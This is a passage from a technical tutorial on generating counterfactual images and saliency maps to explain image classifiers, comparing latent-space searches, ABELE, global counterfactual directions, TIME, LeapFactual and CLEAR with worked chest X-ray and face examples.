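Here $G$ is the generator, $C$ is the classifier's score, $y^{+}$ is the target output and $z_0$ is the latent code of the original image. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of changing the image. In the X-ray example, with a target of 0, suppose that the search has three images to choose from:

| Image | Score | Distance | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
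|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, unchanged | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slightly less haze | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Clear lungs and a smaller heart | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 4.04 |

With a weight of 0.1, the search returns the image with clear lungs and a smaller heart, although the heart's size may have nothing to do with pneumonia. With a weight of 1, it returns the image with slightly less haze, which is just below the threshold. With a weight of 10, the penalty for every change exceeds its benefit, so the search returns the reconstruction. The result changes at weights of about 0.54 and 3.0.

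The weight on the distance penalty depends on the units of the distance, so a weight from one study rarely suits another. One workable approach is to start with a weight so large that the image doesn't change, then halve it until the label flips. The first image with a new label should then differ from the starting image by close to the smallest amount the search can find.

Measuring the distance from the original instead of the reconstruction would let the search lower the objective by correcting the reconstruction's errors. The distance can also be measured between latent codes, which takes less computation but is less informative about the picture. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) warns that a latent search does not guarantee sparse changes in the input. A small step in the latent space may alter pixels all over the X-ray.

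*Latent-CF* (2020) uses a target probability of 0.5 for a counterfactual at the decision boundary. This keeps the change small, but an image scoring 0.49 can return to the original class when the software rounds its pixel values on saving. A target of 0.3 or 0.4 leaves a margin, though the user should still run the saved file through the classifier.

### Following a gradient or a line

A user with white-box access can minimise the objective by gradient descent on the latent code. *Latent-CF* encodes the image, then repeatedly adjusts the code until the classifier's probability for the decoded image is close to the target. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, compare their version to an adversarial attack on the image's representation.

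Cohen and colleagues compute the gradient only once, at the original code, and move in that direction:

$$z_{s} = z_0 + s\, \left.\frac{\partial C(G(z))}{\partial z}\right|_{z_0}$$

They write $\lambda$ for the step length $s$, but this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the weight in the search objective. A short search sets the range of $s$ so that the score falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. A 30% fall may not change a confident classifier's label, so the video may show what weakens a diagnosis without reaching an image the classifier labels "healthy".

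The search can also follow a straight line instead of the gradient. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023) moves the code towards the average code of the target class and submits images decoded along the line to the classifier. The search stops once an image has crossed the decision boundary and its score is within a chosen tolerance of the target. This method only needs to query the classifier, but moving towards an average healthy chest could change the patient's build as well as the haze. To reduce that risk, the method splits the code into a part related to the label and a part that describes the rest, and moves only the first part.

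Random search needs even less from the classifier, only its predicted labels. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) samples codes around the original and widens the radius until the label changes. If the search leaves the range of the training data's codes, it stops and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. The method was designed for tables, but stopping and reporting failure is also worth doing for images, since otherwise the search continues until the generator produces something strange.

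### Evolutionary search with queries only

An evolutionary search keeps a population of latent codes, changes them at random and retains the ones that bring the classifier closest to the target. Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, add momentum, which carries part of each successful step over to the next one. Their algorithm runs as follows:

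1. Draw 50 starting codes, with every number chosen uniformly between −5 and 5. Give each code a momentum vector of zeros.
2. Decode each code, submit the image and add up the squared differences between the classifier's outputs and the target outputs.
3. Keep the ten codes with the smallest errors, together with their momentum vectors.
4. Make two mutated copies of each kept code. For each copy, draw noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5.
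5. If the parent has no momentum yet, use the noise as the step. Otherwise, mix the old step and the noise in proportions of 0.3 and 0.7.
6. Add the step to the code, and store the step as the copy's momentum.
7. Pool the ten parents with the 20 copies, score them as in step 2 and keep the best ten.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the errors are below a chosen threshold, then return the best code.

Suppose that a code's last step was (0.4, −0.2) and that the new noise is (0.1, 0.3). The new step is then:

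$$0.3 \times (0.4, -0.2) + 0.7 \times (0.1, 0.3) = (0.19, 0.15)$$

With momentum, a code at (1.00, 2.00) moves to (1.19, 2.15) instead of (1.10, 2.30). The search keeps a code only if its error is among the ten smallest, so the code's previous step tends to point in a useful direction. Momentum therefore works as a rough substitute for the gradient. It also makes the steps smaller after the first round, because the new noise is scaled to 70% of its size.

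The text and the pseudocode give slightly different stopping rules. In the text, the search stops when the worst code in the population passes the threshold, which most naturally means the worst of the ten kept. The pseudocode takes the worst error before discarding any codes, so all 30 must pass. Both rules are stricter than necessary for a single explanation.

Barbalau and colleagues used the same settings for images, text and tables, and needed about 263 queries on average for an image exemplar. Of the settings they varied, the number of codes kept had the clearest effect on speed, and the search was faster when they kept fewer. Keeping fewer probably also makes the results more alike, which matters to someone who wants to see the whole range of images a classifier accepts.

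The starting range of −5 to 5 is surprisingly wide. If training has pushed a variational autoencoder's codes towards a standard normal distribution, about 95% of their values should lie between −2 and 2, but 60% of the starting values fall outside that range, and the objective has no term that moves them back into it. Some exemplars may therefore come from parts of the latent space where the decoder had very little training.

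### Adapting the search to one image

The search by Barbalau and colleagues finds exemplars of a class. It starts at random codes and has no term for an original image, so an exemplar of "healthy" may show a chest quite unlike the patient's. Explaining one X-ray requires adding the distance term $\lambda\, d(G(z), G(z_0))$ to the error of every code.

The starting codes should also be slightly altered copies of $z_0$, so that the search begins at the patient's own X-ray. The stopping rule should depend only on the classifier's output, because the distance term keeps the total above zero and might prevent it from ever meeting a strict threshold. After the first flip, the user can run a fixed number of further rounds, then return the flipped image with the smallest distance.

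In the published test, all 1,000 searches for exemplars succeeded. That success rate doesn't apply to the adapted search, which is harder because it must reach the target label while staying close to one particular image.

### Generators trained on other data

Outside auditors often can't access the classifier's training images. Barbalau and colleagues tested this case on a network that sorts greyscale photographs of faces into seven expressions with 67.4% test accuracy. They trained a variational autoencoder on photographs separate from the classifier's training set, and the search still found convincing happy and surprised faces. A GAN did less well and seemed to produce realistic faces only when trained on the same data as the classifier.

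They then trained the autoencoder without any surprised faces, and the search still produced faces that looked surprised. The same happened when they left out happy faces. The evidence is only visual, with four faces shown for each class in each condition. Surprised faces were probably also easy to assemble from other classes, since frightened faces have wide eyes and open mouths too. A chest tube would be harder to produce if none of the generator's training X-rays contained one, because X-rays without tubes offer little from which to build one.

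In their supplement, however, a ready-made GAN trained on celebrity portraits produced realistic happy and neutral faces of 512 by 512 pixels for the same classifier. A GAN's results may therefore depend more on the amount and quality of its training data than on whether the classifier was trained on the same data. Barbalau and colleagues had to shrink each portrait and convert it to greyscale to match the classifier's input. The colour and most of the fine detail that make these exemplars look convincing therefore never reached the classifier and explain nothing about it.

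Correlations in the generator's training data can also mislead, though less visibly. Barbalau and colleagues used census records to explain a random forest that predicts income. All the high-income exemplars were men born in the United States, while the low-income exemplars included people born in Mexico, and the researchers inferred that the classifier was biased. They may be right, but the generator was trained on the same census, in which sex, birthplace and income are correlated. It could produce American men for "high income" even if birthplace had no effect on the forest's predictions. Changing only the birthplace in a record and resubmitting it would show whether it does. An X-ray exemplar that shows both haze and a tube needs the same kind of check.

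### ABELE

ABELE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, works on a single image from the start and needs only the labels the classifier assigns. It generates codes near the image's latent code, decodes them into images, has the classifier label those images, and fits a decision tree to the codes and their labels. It then generates more images, guided by the tree.

The generator is an adversarial autoencoder with very short codes. Guidotti and colleagues used 4 numbers for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs. Once the encoder has turned the image into a code $z$, a genetic algorithm builds the neighbourhood. The algorithm comes from LORE, a method for tables that *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced. LORE builds one half of the neighbourhood from cases with the original label and the other half from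 cases with a different label. Carried over to a latent code $h$, the fitness for the second half is:

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(h) = I[\text{label differs}] + \big(1 - d(h, z)\big) - I[h = z]$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. Any code that flips the label therefore scores higher than any code that does not, and distance only affects the ranking of codes with the same result, so the user has no weight $\lambda$ to choose. For example, a code at distance 0.6 whose image has a different label scores 1.4, while a code at distance 0.1 with the original label scores 0.9.

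LORE starts with identical copies of the original and runs for ten generations. In each generation, it swaps some values between pairs (with probability 0.5) and replaces some values at random (with probability 0.2). The first differences must come from the random replacements, since swapping values between identical copies changes nothing.

The autoencoder's discriminator then scores each code from 0 to 1 for plausibility, and ABELE discards those below 0.5. A higher cut-off keeps only more reliable codes but slows the search. The discriminator assesses the code rather than the picture, so a code that produces a blurred image can still pass.

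The classifier labels the decoded images, and ABELE trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the latent numbers, as a surrogate for the classifier near this image. The path that leads to the original image's label gives a rule, and paths to other labels give counter-rules. ABELE picks the counter-rules that break the fewest conditions of the original rule.

Metta and colleagues give an example for a photograph of a mole. The rule for "mole" has six conditions, including that latent number 7 is greater than −1.01. The counter-rule has only one condition. If number 7 is −1.01 or less, the tree predicts basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A doctor can't use "number 7", so ABELE draws random codes that satisfy a rule, filters them again and decodes them into images. These images are called exemplars if their codes satisfy the original rule, and counter-exemplars, or counterfactual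 images, if their codes satisfy a counter-rule.

The published steps check these final images against the tree and the discriminator, but not against the classifier. The tree only approximates the classifier, so the classifier could still label an image "mole" even if it was made to fit the tree's "cancer" rule. Querying the classifier once with each final image would show whether this has happened.

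The results are easy to interpret for handwritten digits. One exemplar of a nine looks very much like a four, but the top of its loop is closed. A counter-exemplar has a gap at the top, and the classifier labels it a four. Guidotti and colleagues also decode points along a straight line in the latent space from the original to a counter-exemplar, which shows roughly where the label changes.

The code page, *Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars*, lists the neural network libraries TensorFlow and Keras among its requirements, but ABELE can explain any kind of classifier, and Guidotti and colleagues also used it on random forests. ABELE did well on fidelity and stability in their own tests, which used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Moving to larger images requires substantial work. Metta and colleagues needed 256 latent numbers because shorter codes gave images that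 were too blurred and too similar. With so many numbers and a modest neighbourhood, a decision tree can easily find a condition that fits by chance. Running ABELE twice and comparing which numbers appear in the rules is an easy precaution.

### Reading ABELE's difference map

ABELE also returns a map, which it makes by subtracting each exemplar from the original and taking the median at every pixel:

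$$s_i = \operatorname{median}_{e}\,\big(x_i - e_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is pixel $i$ of the original and $e_i$ is the same pixel in an exemplar. Guidotti and colleagues colour the map yellow where the original and the exemplars agree, blue where something appears only in the original, and red where something appears only in the exemplars. They interpret the yellow areas as parts that must stay the same for the image to keep its label, and the blue and red areas as parts that can vary.

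A value near zero in ABELE's map supposedly marks an essential pixel, whereas in a plain gradient map it means that a small change to the pixel hardly affects the score. Large values in ABELE's map mark pixels that can change without changing the predicted class. Most people look for the strongest colours in a heat map, so they will pick out the least important parts of this one.

Reading yellow as "essential" is also too strong. Four invented pixels from an X-ray, with three exemplars each, show why:

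| Pixel | Original | Exemplars | Differences | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the haze | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 |
| Black corner of the image | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Lung tissue | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0 |
| Edge of the heart | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first three pixels are equally yellow, but for different reasons. The haze may be essential. The corner is yellow because every X-ray in the example is black there, and Guidotti and colleagues set the background aside when they discuss the essential areas. The lung tissue is not essential, since it varies widely among images with the same label, but it is yellow because its differences cancel out. A second map showing how much the exemplars vary at each pixel would reveal the third case. To check the first two, the user has to change the region and submit the image again.

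Reconstruction errors also appear in the map, because the formula subtracts generated exemplars from the real image. If the autoencoder blurs every edge, the outlines of the ribs will show up in blue and red although no exemplar has different ribs. Subtracting the exemplars from the reconstruction avoids this.

The formula also uses only images that kept the label, and no counter-exemplars. It therefore does not support the statement by Guidotti and colleagues that the map highlights areas that push the image towards another label. Metta and colleagues use the same formula and present the two colours as positive and negative contributions to the decision, which the formula does not support either. A map of what would change the label requires the counter-exemplars, ideally one at a time, because a median over several that change the image in different ways may match none of them.

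### Failures and their signs

A blurred reconstruction is the easiest failure to notice, and it usually changes the classifier's score before the search begins. The latent code may be too short, there may be too few training images, or the generator may have been trained only on pixel differences. A longer code helps up to a point, but if it is too long, the search may flip the label by changing only scattered spots in the picture, much as an adversarial attack does. If no code length gives both a sharp image and an understandable change, a gradient map may be the better choice for that finding.

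A search has stalled when the score stops changing before it crosses the threshold. Gradient searches are prone to stalling. Barbalau and colleagues saw the gradient shrink from around 0.1 to around 0.00000001 within five steps, and even with momentum, 45 of 1,000 gradient searches stalled. *LeapFactual* adds that the problem is worse with many classes, because the route to the target may cross regions belonging to other labels. If the classifier is very confident, differentiating the raw score instead of the probability can help.

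The weight or the generator may also cause a stall. To find out which, the user can set $\lambda$ to zero and search for any exemplar of the target class from random starting codes. If that succeeds, the generator can produce the class, and the problem is more likely the weight or the starting point. If it fails repeatedly, the generator probably can't produce the features the classifier uses, as with the ordinary GAN for retinas.

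When several attributes change together, the counterfactual gets the right label but doesn't show which change mattered. A smaller heart and clearer lungs may appear together only because they often do in the training X-rays. StylEx therefore moves one attribute at a time, in both directions, and records the effect on the classifier's score. If no single attribute flips the label, it keeps adding the most influential remaining one until the label flips. This can take many attributes. For cats and dogs, changing ten attributes flipped the label for only 25% of the images, and it took 40 to reach 94%.

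Without a generator of this kind, the user can still undo the changes one by one. For example, they can restore the original heart, keep the clearer lungs, and query the classifier once to see whether the label flips back. Pasting in the original heart may leave a visible seam, so if part of the latent code controls the heart, it is better to restore that part instead.

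## Learning the search in advance: proxy models, text prompts and flows

The searches described so far start from scratch for every image. This repeats work if the classifier responds to much the same changes in most images, so some newer methods do part of the work once, in advance. They learn either how the classifier's score responds when an image changes or which labels the classifier gives to a large collection of images. An explanation learned only from labels can show a feature that tends to accompany the label without causing the classifier to assign it.

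### Directions learned from one image

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, looked for directions in a latent space that flip the label of almost any image. Their generator is a diffusion autoencoder, which describes an image in two parts. The encoder gives a semantic code, typically of 512 numbers, and running the diffusion model backwards gives a noise map as large as the image. The noise map controls only fine details such as single strands of hair, so the method keeps it fixed and changes the semantic code:

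1. Take any one image and compute its semantic code and noise map.
2. Add a random vector to the code, drawn from a ball of radius 4, and decode the result with the original noise map. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
3. Submit every decoded image to the classifier and record its score. Also measure its perceptual distance from the original.
4. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the semantic code.
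5. Compute the gradient of the proxy's predictions at the original code.
6. To explain a new image, encode it and move its code against this gradient in small steps. Decode and classify the image at each step, and keep the one with the lowest total of score and weighted distance.

The gradient in step 5 is:

$$d_g = \nabla_z\big(p_f(z) + \lambda\, p_s(z)\big)$$

Here $p_f$ is the predicted score, $p_s$ is the predicted distance and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for changing the image, as in the search objective for a single image. The score is positive for the original label and negative after the label flips. The user differentiates the proxy, so they don't need a gradient from the classifier.

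Suppose the code had only two numbers and the original image scored 2. According to the proxy, raising the first number by 1 lowers the score by 0.8, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 0.2. If we ignore the distance term, the direction to follow, scaled to a length of 1, is (0.97, 0.24), and the score falls by about 0.82 per unit. The label flips when the score reaches 0, after about 2.4 units. Sobieski and Biecek search only up to a distance of 3, so an image that started with a score of 3 would keep its label.

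Estimating the gradient by changing the 512 numbers one at a time would take only 513 queries, while the proxy needed about 1,000 to come close to its best result and stopped improving at about 8,000. But the proxy's gradient covers a wider region. In 512 dimensions, over 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 1% of its radius, so nearly all the altered codes are about 4 units from the original. Summarising such a wide region probably helps the direction work on other images.

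The proxy also provides second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. They form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the predicted total bends most sharply. Sobieski and Biecek use these as further search directions to get several explanations of the same image. A sharp bend does not guarantee a falling score, and an eigenvector has no preferred sign, so it is worth searching both ways along each one.

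The method needs the classifier's scores, because with labels alone the proxy would have nothing to fit unless some altered images already had a different label. The method also needs a generator for the right kind of image. It can find a direction from only one image, and each new image then takes 128 queries, one for each step of the line search. On faces, the classifier's probability fell smoothly along the direction, so repeatedly halving the interval could probably find where the label changes in about seven queries.

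For chest X-rays, Sobieski and Biecek trained the generator on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 images, and found one gradient direction for each of five labels:

| Label | Flip rate, gradient direction | Flip rate, best eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Fluid around the lung | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 78.3% | 99.2% |
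| Lung lesion | 74.7% | 55.2% |

For a partly collapsed lung, one eigenvector did far better than the gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which the predicted total falls fastest for one patient, and that direction may not work for most others. A low flip rate is therefore a reason to try the eigenvectors before concluding that the generator is at fault.

Moving along the same direction can visibly change different images in different ways. With a classifier of perceived age, one direction changed a woman's skin and mouth but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because moustaches are more common in photographs of older people. Averaging the absolute changes over many images shows what the direction alters overall. For age, the average highlighted the eyebrows, the mouth area and one side of the chin. The same average for "collapsed lung" could help an auditor check whether a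 classifier relies on chest tubes, at least if the tubes usually lie in similar places.

The starting image affects what the explanation shows. In a test with five starting images, the flip rate for age stayed close to 96%, but the directions changed the eyes and chin in visibly different ways. Each direction is one way to change the label, and the classifier may respond to several.

Sobieski and Biecek also used a generator trained only on faces to explain a classifier of everyday photographs. Its edits changed the classifier's label from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" for 88% of banjo images, and from "cowboy hat" to "sombrero" for 90% of cowboy hat images. They regard this as evidence that the method works even with unsuitable training data. That seems doubtful for the banjos, because training on faces gave the generator little chance to learn what a guitar looks like. It may instead have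 blurred the photographs or added patterns that happen to change the classifier's score, much as an adversarial attack does. Someone has to look at the images before treating a high flip rate as evidence for a method.

### Turning the line search into a map

A line search produces a series of images with gradually changing scores, and Sobieski and Biecek reuse these images to make a saliency map. They start from Latent Integrated Gradients, which Dravid and colleagues introduced with medXGAN. Latent Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's gradients at every stage.

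medXGAN is a GAN whose latent code has two parts, one for the anatomy and one for the disease. Setting the disease part to zero means "healthy". During training, the classifier assesses each generated scan, and the generator incurs a penalty if the result differs from the label requested. Fitting a code to a real scan involves the classifier again, because the reconstruction must match its output as well as the pixels. The user then sets the disease part to zero, which gives a healthy version of the same anatomy to serve as the baseline:

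$$\mathrm{LIG} = \big[G(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1, 0)\big] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

Here $z_1$ is the anatomy, $z_2$ is the disease and $f$ is the classifier's output. This version passes through generated scans with less and less disease, instead of the dimmed copies of the scan that ordinary Integrated Gradients uses with a black baseline. On brain scans, its maps used about a fifth as many pixels.

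However, the formula doesn't guarantee completeness. It multiplies each pixel's total change by its average gradient, and these products are guaranteed to add up to the change in the output only if every pixel changes at a steady rate. In a series of generated scans, a pixel may brighten first and darken later, so a reader can't treat the values as shares of the change in the output.

Dravid and colleagues also tested a simpler medXGAN map, the difference between the diseased and healthy versions. They replaced the highlighted pixels with the scan's average brightness and measured how far the classifier's output for disease fell. The average fall on COVID-19 X-rays was 0.91 for medXGAN and 0.83 for Grad-CAM, and on brain scans it was 0.97 and 0.89. They do not report whether they replaced the same number of pixels for both maps, which a fair comparison requires. The generated X-rays were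 also unusually clear cases, since the classifier's output matched the requested label for 93.7% of them but the correct label for only 75.0% of real ones.

The black-box version of Sobieski and Biecek takes its baseline from the line search, at the point where the classifier's probability is close to zero. It then replaces the gradient with a ratio that needs only queries:

$$A_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m-1} \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{f(x^{k+1}) - f(x^{k})}{x_i^{k+1} - x_i^{k}}$$

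The images $x^1$ to $x^m$ lead from the original $x$ to the baseline $x'$, and a step that leaves pixel $i$ unchanged counts as zero.

This ratio is a poor substitute for a gradient. A pixel's gradient describes the effect of changing that pixel alone, but the top of the ratio is the effect of changing the whole image. Suppose that a "smile" score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1 over three images:

| Pixel | Brightness in the three images | Value on the map |
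|---|---|---|
| Tooth | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Hair, darkening steadily | 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Hair, darkening in the second step only | 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Hair, darkening and then brightening | 0.50, 0.40, 0.48 | −0.01 |

The map assigns the whole fall of 0.8 to any pixel that changes at a steady rate, even if the change is tiny or the classifier doesn't respond to that pixel. The map therefore depends heavily on how evenly each pixel changes.

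Sobieski and Biecek show an example in which the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose, and they find their maps more concise than plain difference images on every dataset. Conciseness doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels influenced the classifier. Their pseudocode also overwrites a pixel's value at each step instead of summing the steps, so it is unclear whether the published maps were made by overwriting or summing.

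A user with black-box access can get a more trustworthy map by copying patches of the original image into the counterfactual one at a time and recording how far the classifier's score moves back toward its original value. A 14 by 14 grid of patches takes 196 queries.

### Text prompts learned from sorted images

TIME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, needs only labels from the classifier. Its generator is Stable Diffusion, a ready-made diffusion model that turns a written prompt into a picture. The model represents each word as a vector. A user can add a new word by adjusting a fresh vector until prompts that contain it reproduce a set of example images. Such a word is only a list of numbers, so nobody can read it as an explanation. TIME uses these words as follows:

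1. Learn a context word from all the classifier's training images. For portraits, it represents a centred face.
2. Run the classifier on these images and sort them by predicted label.
3. Learn a class word from the images under each label, with the context word in the same prompt.
4. To explain an image, run the diffusion model backwards with the prompt for the current label until the image is partly noise.
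5. Remove the noise again with the prompt for the target label.
6. Submit the result to the classifier. If the label has not changed, try again with more noise or a stronger prompt.

In step 5, TIME also steers away from the old label. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise $\varepsilon$ under both prompts, and TIME combines the estimates:

$$\varepsilon = (1 + w)\,\varepsilon_{\text{target}} - w\,\varepsilon_{\text{current}}$$

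A larger $w$ makes the steering stronger. In a test on 1,000 faces, steering away from the current label raised the flip rate from 75.9% to 92.9%. The context word helped about as much.

The amount of noise and the value of $w$ control the tradeoff between flipping the label and keeping the image close to the original, as the weight on distance does in an ordinary search. With 25 of the 50 noise steps and $w = 3$, only 30.1% of the labels flipped, and the faces had a similarity score of 0.90 with the originals. With 35 steps and $w = 5$, 95.0% flipped, but the similarity score fell to 0.63. Jeanneret and colleagues start with low settings and raise them only for images that fail, so their main flip rates include successes after up to four attempts.

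More seriously, TIME's reliance on labels means it can fail to distinguish classifiers that use different features. Suppose one classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the edge of the lung and another by the chest tube, and every collapsed lung in the training images has a tube. Both classifiers sort the images identically, so TIME learns the same prompts for both and proposes the same edited X-ray, probably with a healthier lung and no tube. Both classifiers then change their label, so the edit doesn't show which one relied on the tube. The proxy method could separate them because it records how each classifier's score responds to altered images, but only if the generator varies the lung and the tube separately.

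The two methods have a direct comparison on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, with classifiers for age and smiling. Sobieski and Biecek took TIME's figures from the work of Jeanneret and colleagues:

| Measure | Age, gradient direction | Age, TIME | Smile, gradient direction | Smile, TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 96.0% | 89.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Still recognised as the same person | 99.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
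| Facial attributes changed, on average | 4.51 | 4.19 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| FID (lower is better) | 9.47 | 20.9 | 7.26 | 10.98 |
| COUT (higher is better) | 0.295 | 0.312 | 0.508 | 0.630 |

FID compares the overall statistics of edited and real images. COUT measures how strongly the classifier's output shifts towards the new label as the edited image gradually replaces the original.

The gradient direction did better on six of eight measures for each attribute, although one of the six, a variant of FID, is not comparable because the two groups split the images differently. The difference was clearest for age, where a face-recognition network classified about one in five of TIME's edited faces as a different person, so those edits must have changed much more than age. TIME did better on COUT, the only measure in the table besides the flip rate that involves the classifier being explained.

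The gradient direction was also at a disadvantage because its generator was trained on a different collection of faces and its information about the classifier came from one image. TIME used the classifier's own training images, which outside auditors often don't have.

TIME does worse when a decision depends on something small in a busy scene. Jeanneret and colleagues applied it to a classifier that decides from a street photograph whether a car should stop or drive on. TIME flipped 81.8% of the decisions but changed most of the picture. ACE, which combines a diffusion model with gradient-based adversarial attacks, flipped 99.9% with far smaller edits, mainly to details such as red lights.

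### Flows that remove and reinsert a label

*LeapFactual* also learns from predicted labels, but it moves the latent codes of an existing generator. It trains a flow, a network that gives a velocity for every point in the latent space. A code that follows these velocities moves gradually from one distribution to another.

Each training example pairs a random code $z_0$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, with the code $z_1$ of an image that the classifier labels $c$. The network $v$ sees a point somewhere on the line between them, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$, and learns to predict the displacement:

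$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(t, z_t, c) - (z_1 - z_0) \big\rVert^2$$

Running the flow backwards with label $c$ maps an image's code into a normal distribution shared by all classes, so ideally the result no longer shows which label the image had. For a handwritten digit, the writing style remains. Running the flow forwards with another label then adds that label's features.

A full round trip can change an image more than necessary, so *LeapFactual* makes a series of partial trips, called leaps. Each leap removes a little of the current label's information and adds a little of the target's, and the classifier then labels the decoded image. Once that label matches the target, both halves of a leap use the same label and cancel out, so the search stops by itself.

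An optional second phase adds more of the target label than it removes, which moves the image towards typical members of the target class. The classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place, so an image that has only just crossed it may not look like the target class. This phase is useful for learning about the class or for making new training images, as in a test on photographs of galaxies. The image from before this phase is more useful to an auditor, because an image that gets the target label without looking like that class reveals a mistake by the classifier.

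The method needs only a label for each training image and another after each leap, so the classifier can be a random forest or even a person. A new classifier requires a new flow but not a new generator. The problem with the chest tube remains because the flow treats any feature that differs between the labels as class information, including a tube that the classifier ignores.

*LeapFactual* tests the method on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with tools for measuring properties such as the thickness of the strokes. The table shows the share of images that received the target label and the average relative change in two properties:

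| Method | Target label reached | Change in thickness | Change in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in the latent space | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.248 |
| Conditional generator | 0.942 | 0.086 | 0.256 |
| LeapFactual | 0.987 | 0.081 | 0.167 |
| LeapFactual with the extra push | 0.991 | 0.090 | 0.230 |

The gradient search did worst because many of its searches stalled before reaching the target. The conditional generator takes the desired label as an extra input and avoids that problem, but it learned from the digits' true labels, so the classifier had no influence on its images. The classifier recognises 96.58% of real digits, so even a perfect generator of digits would probably have scored about that. Some of LeapFactual's lead over the conditional generator may therefore come from training on the classifier's own labels.

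A second test tries to show that the classifier could be a person. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, stood in for the human judge and labelled 20,000 generated portraits as "face" or "smiling face". The flow learned from these labels, and CLIP also judged the results:

| Leaps | Target label reached | Perceptual distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.706 | 0.149 |
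| 10 | 0.957 | 0.171 |
| 15 | 0.982 | 0.176 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.180 |

The distance between two randomly chosen faces is 0.555, so the portraits stayed fairly close to the originals even after 20 leaps. Most of the benefit came within the first ten leaps.

The test shows that the method works without gradients, but not that it would work with human labellers. CLIP always gives the same answer for the same image, while a tired person may not. Labelling 20,000 portraits at five seconds each would also take a person about 28 hours. The generator made the portraits, so their latent codes were already known and the test avoided the reconstruction errors that occur with real photographs.

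### What recent methods require from the classifier

Newer methods do not necessarily need less access to the classifier. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a ready-made flow as the generator and needs no further training, but it differentiates the classifier at each of 20 steps. It weakens any part of the classifier's gradient that opposes the flow's direction and keeps the rest. It also runs Grad-CAM on the classifier to decide where it may edit. For smiles, the editable region starts from the top 5% of pixels, and CLEAR copies everything outside the final region from the original photograph.

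CLEAR flipped 99.6% of the labels for smiling and all of the labels for age. Its FID for smiling was 2.18, compared with 10.98 for TIME. Much of that advantage may come from the copied pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues found that ACE's FID for smiling rose from 3.21 to 26.1 when they left out its final clean-up step, which keeps most of the original pixels.

Because CLEAR uses Grad-CAM to choose the region, it also can't show anything outside that region that the classifier relies on. Agreement between an image from CLEAR and a Grad-CAM map therefore doesn't independently confirm either.

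Zeng and colleagues compare CLEAR with several other diffusion methods. DiME and its faster successor MaskDiME follow the classifier's gradient while they remove noise from the image, and LDCE does the same in a latent space. Someone with black-box access has to choose from the first three rows of the table:

| Method | What it does with the classifier | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, from Jeanneret and colleagues | Queries it for labels | The classifier's training images and a text-to-image model |
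| *LeapFactual* | Queries it for labels | A trained generator and many images, real or generated |
| Global directions, from Sobieski and Biecek | Queries it for scores | A trained diffusion autoencoder and one image |
| DiME, MaskDiME and ACE | Differentiates it | A diffusion model |
| LDCE | Differentiates it | A latent diffusion model |
| medXGAN, from Dravid and colleagues | Differentiates it, including while training the GAN | Scans to train a GAN for each classifier |
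| CLEAR, from Zeng and colleagues | Differentiates it and reads its activations for Grad-CAM | A trained latent flow model |

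## Checking fidelity: does the explanation match what the classifier uses?

An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the classifier. The classifier usually assigned the target label to the conditional generator's handwritten digits, although it had no influence on how they were generated. A saliency map that only traced the outline of the lungs would also look sensible. Researchers therefore try to measure fidelity, but they use the word for several quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

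### Measures that share a name

Surrogate agreement is how often a surrogate model predicts the same label as the classifier on altered versions of an image. The usual measure for counterfactual images is the flip rate, the share of them that change the classifier's label. A deletion curve tracks a class's score as the user removes pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them, and an insertion curve tracks it as the user adds them in that order to an empty or blurred image. In a planted-feature test, researchers put a known shortcut, such as a printed tag, into the training data and check whether the explanation reveals it.

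| Measure | Saliency maps | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
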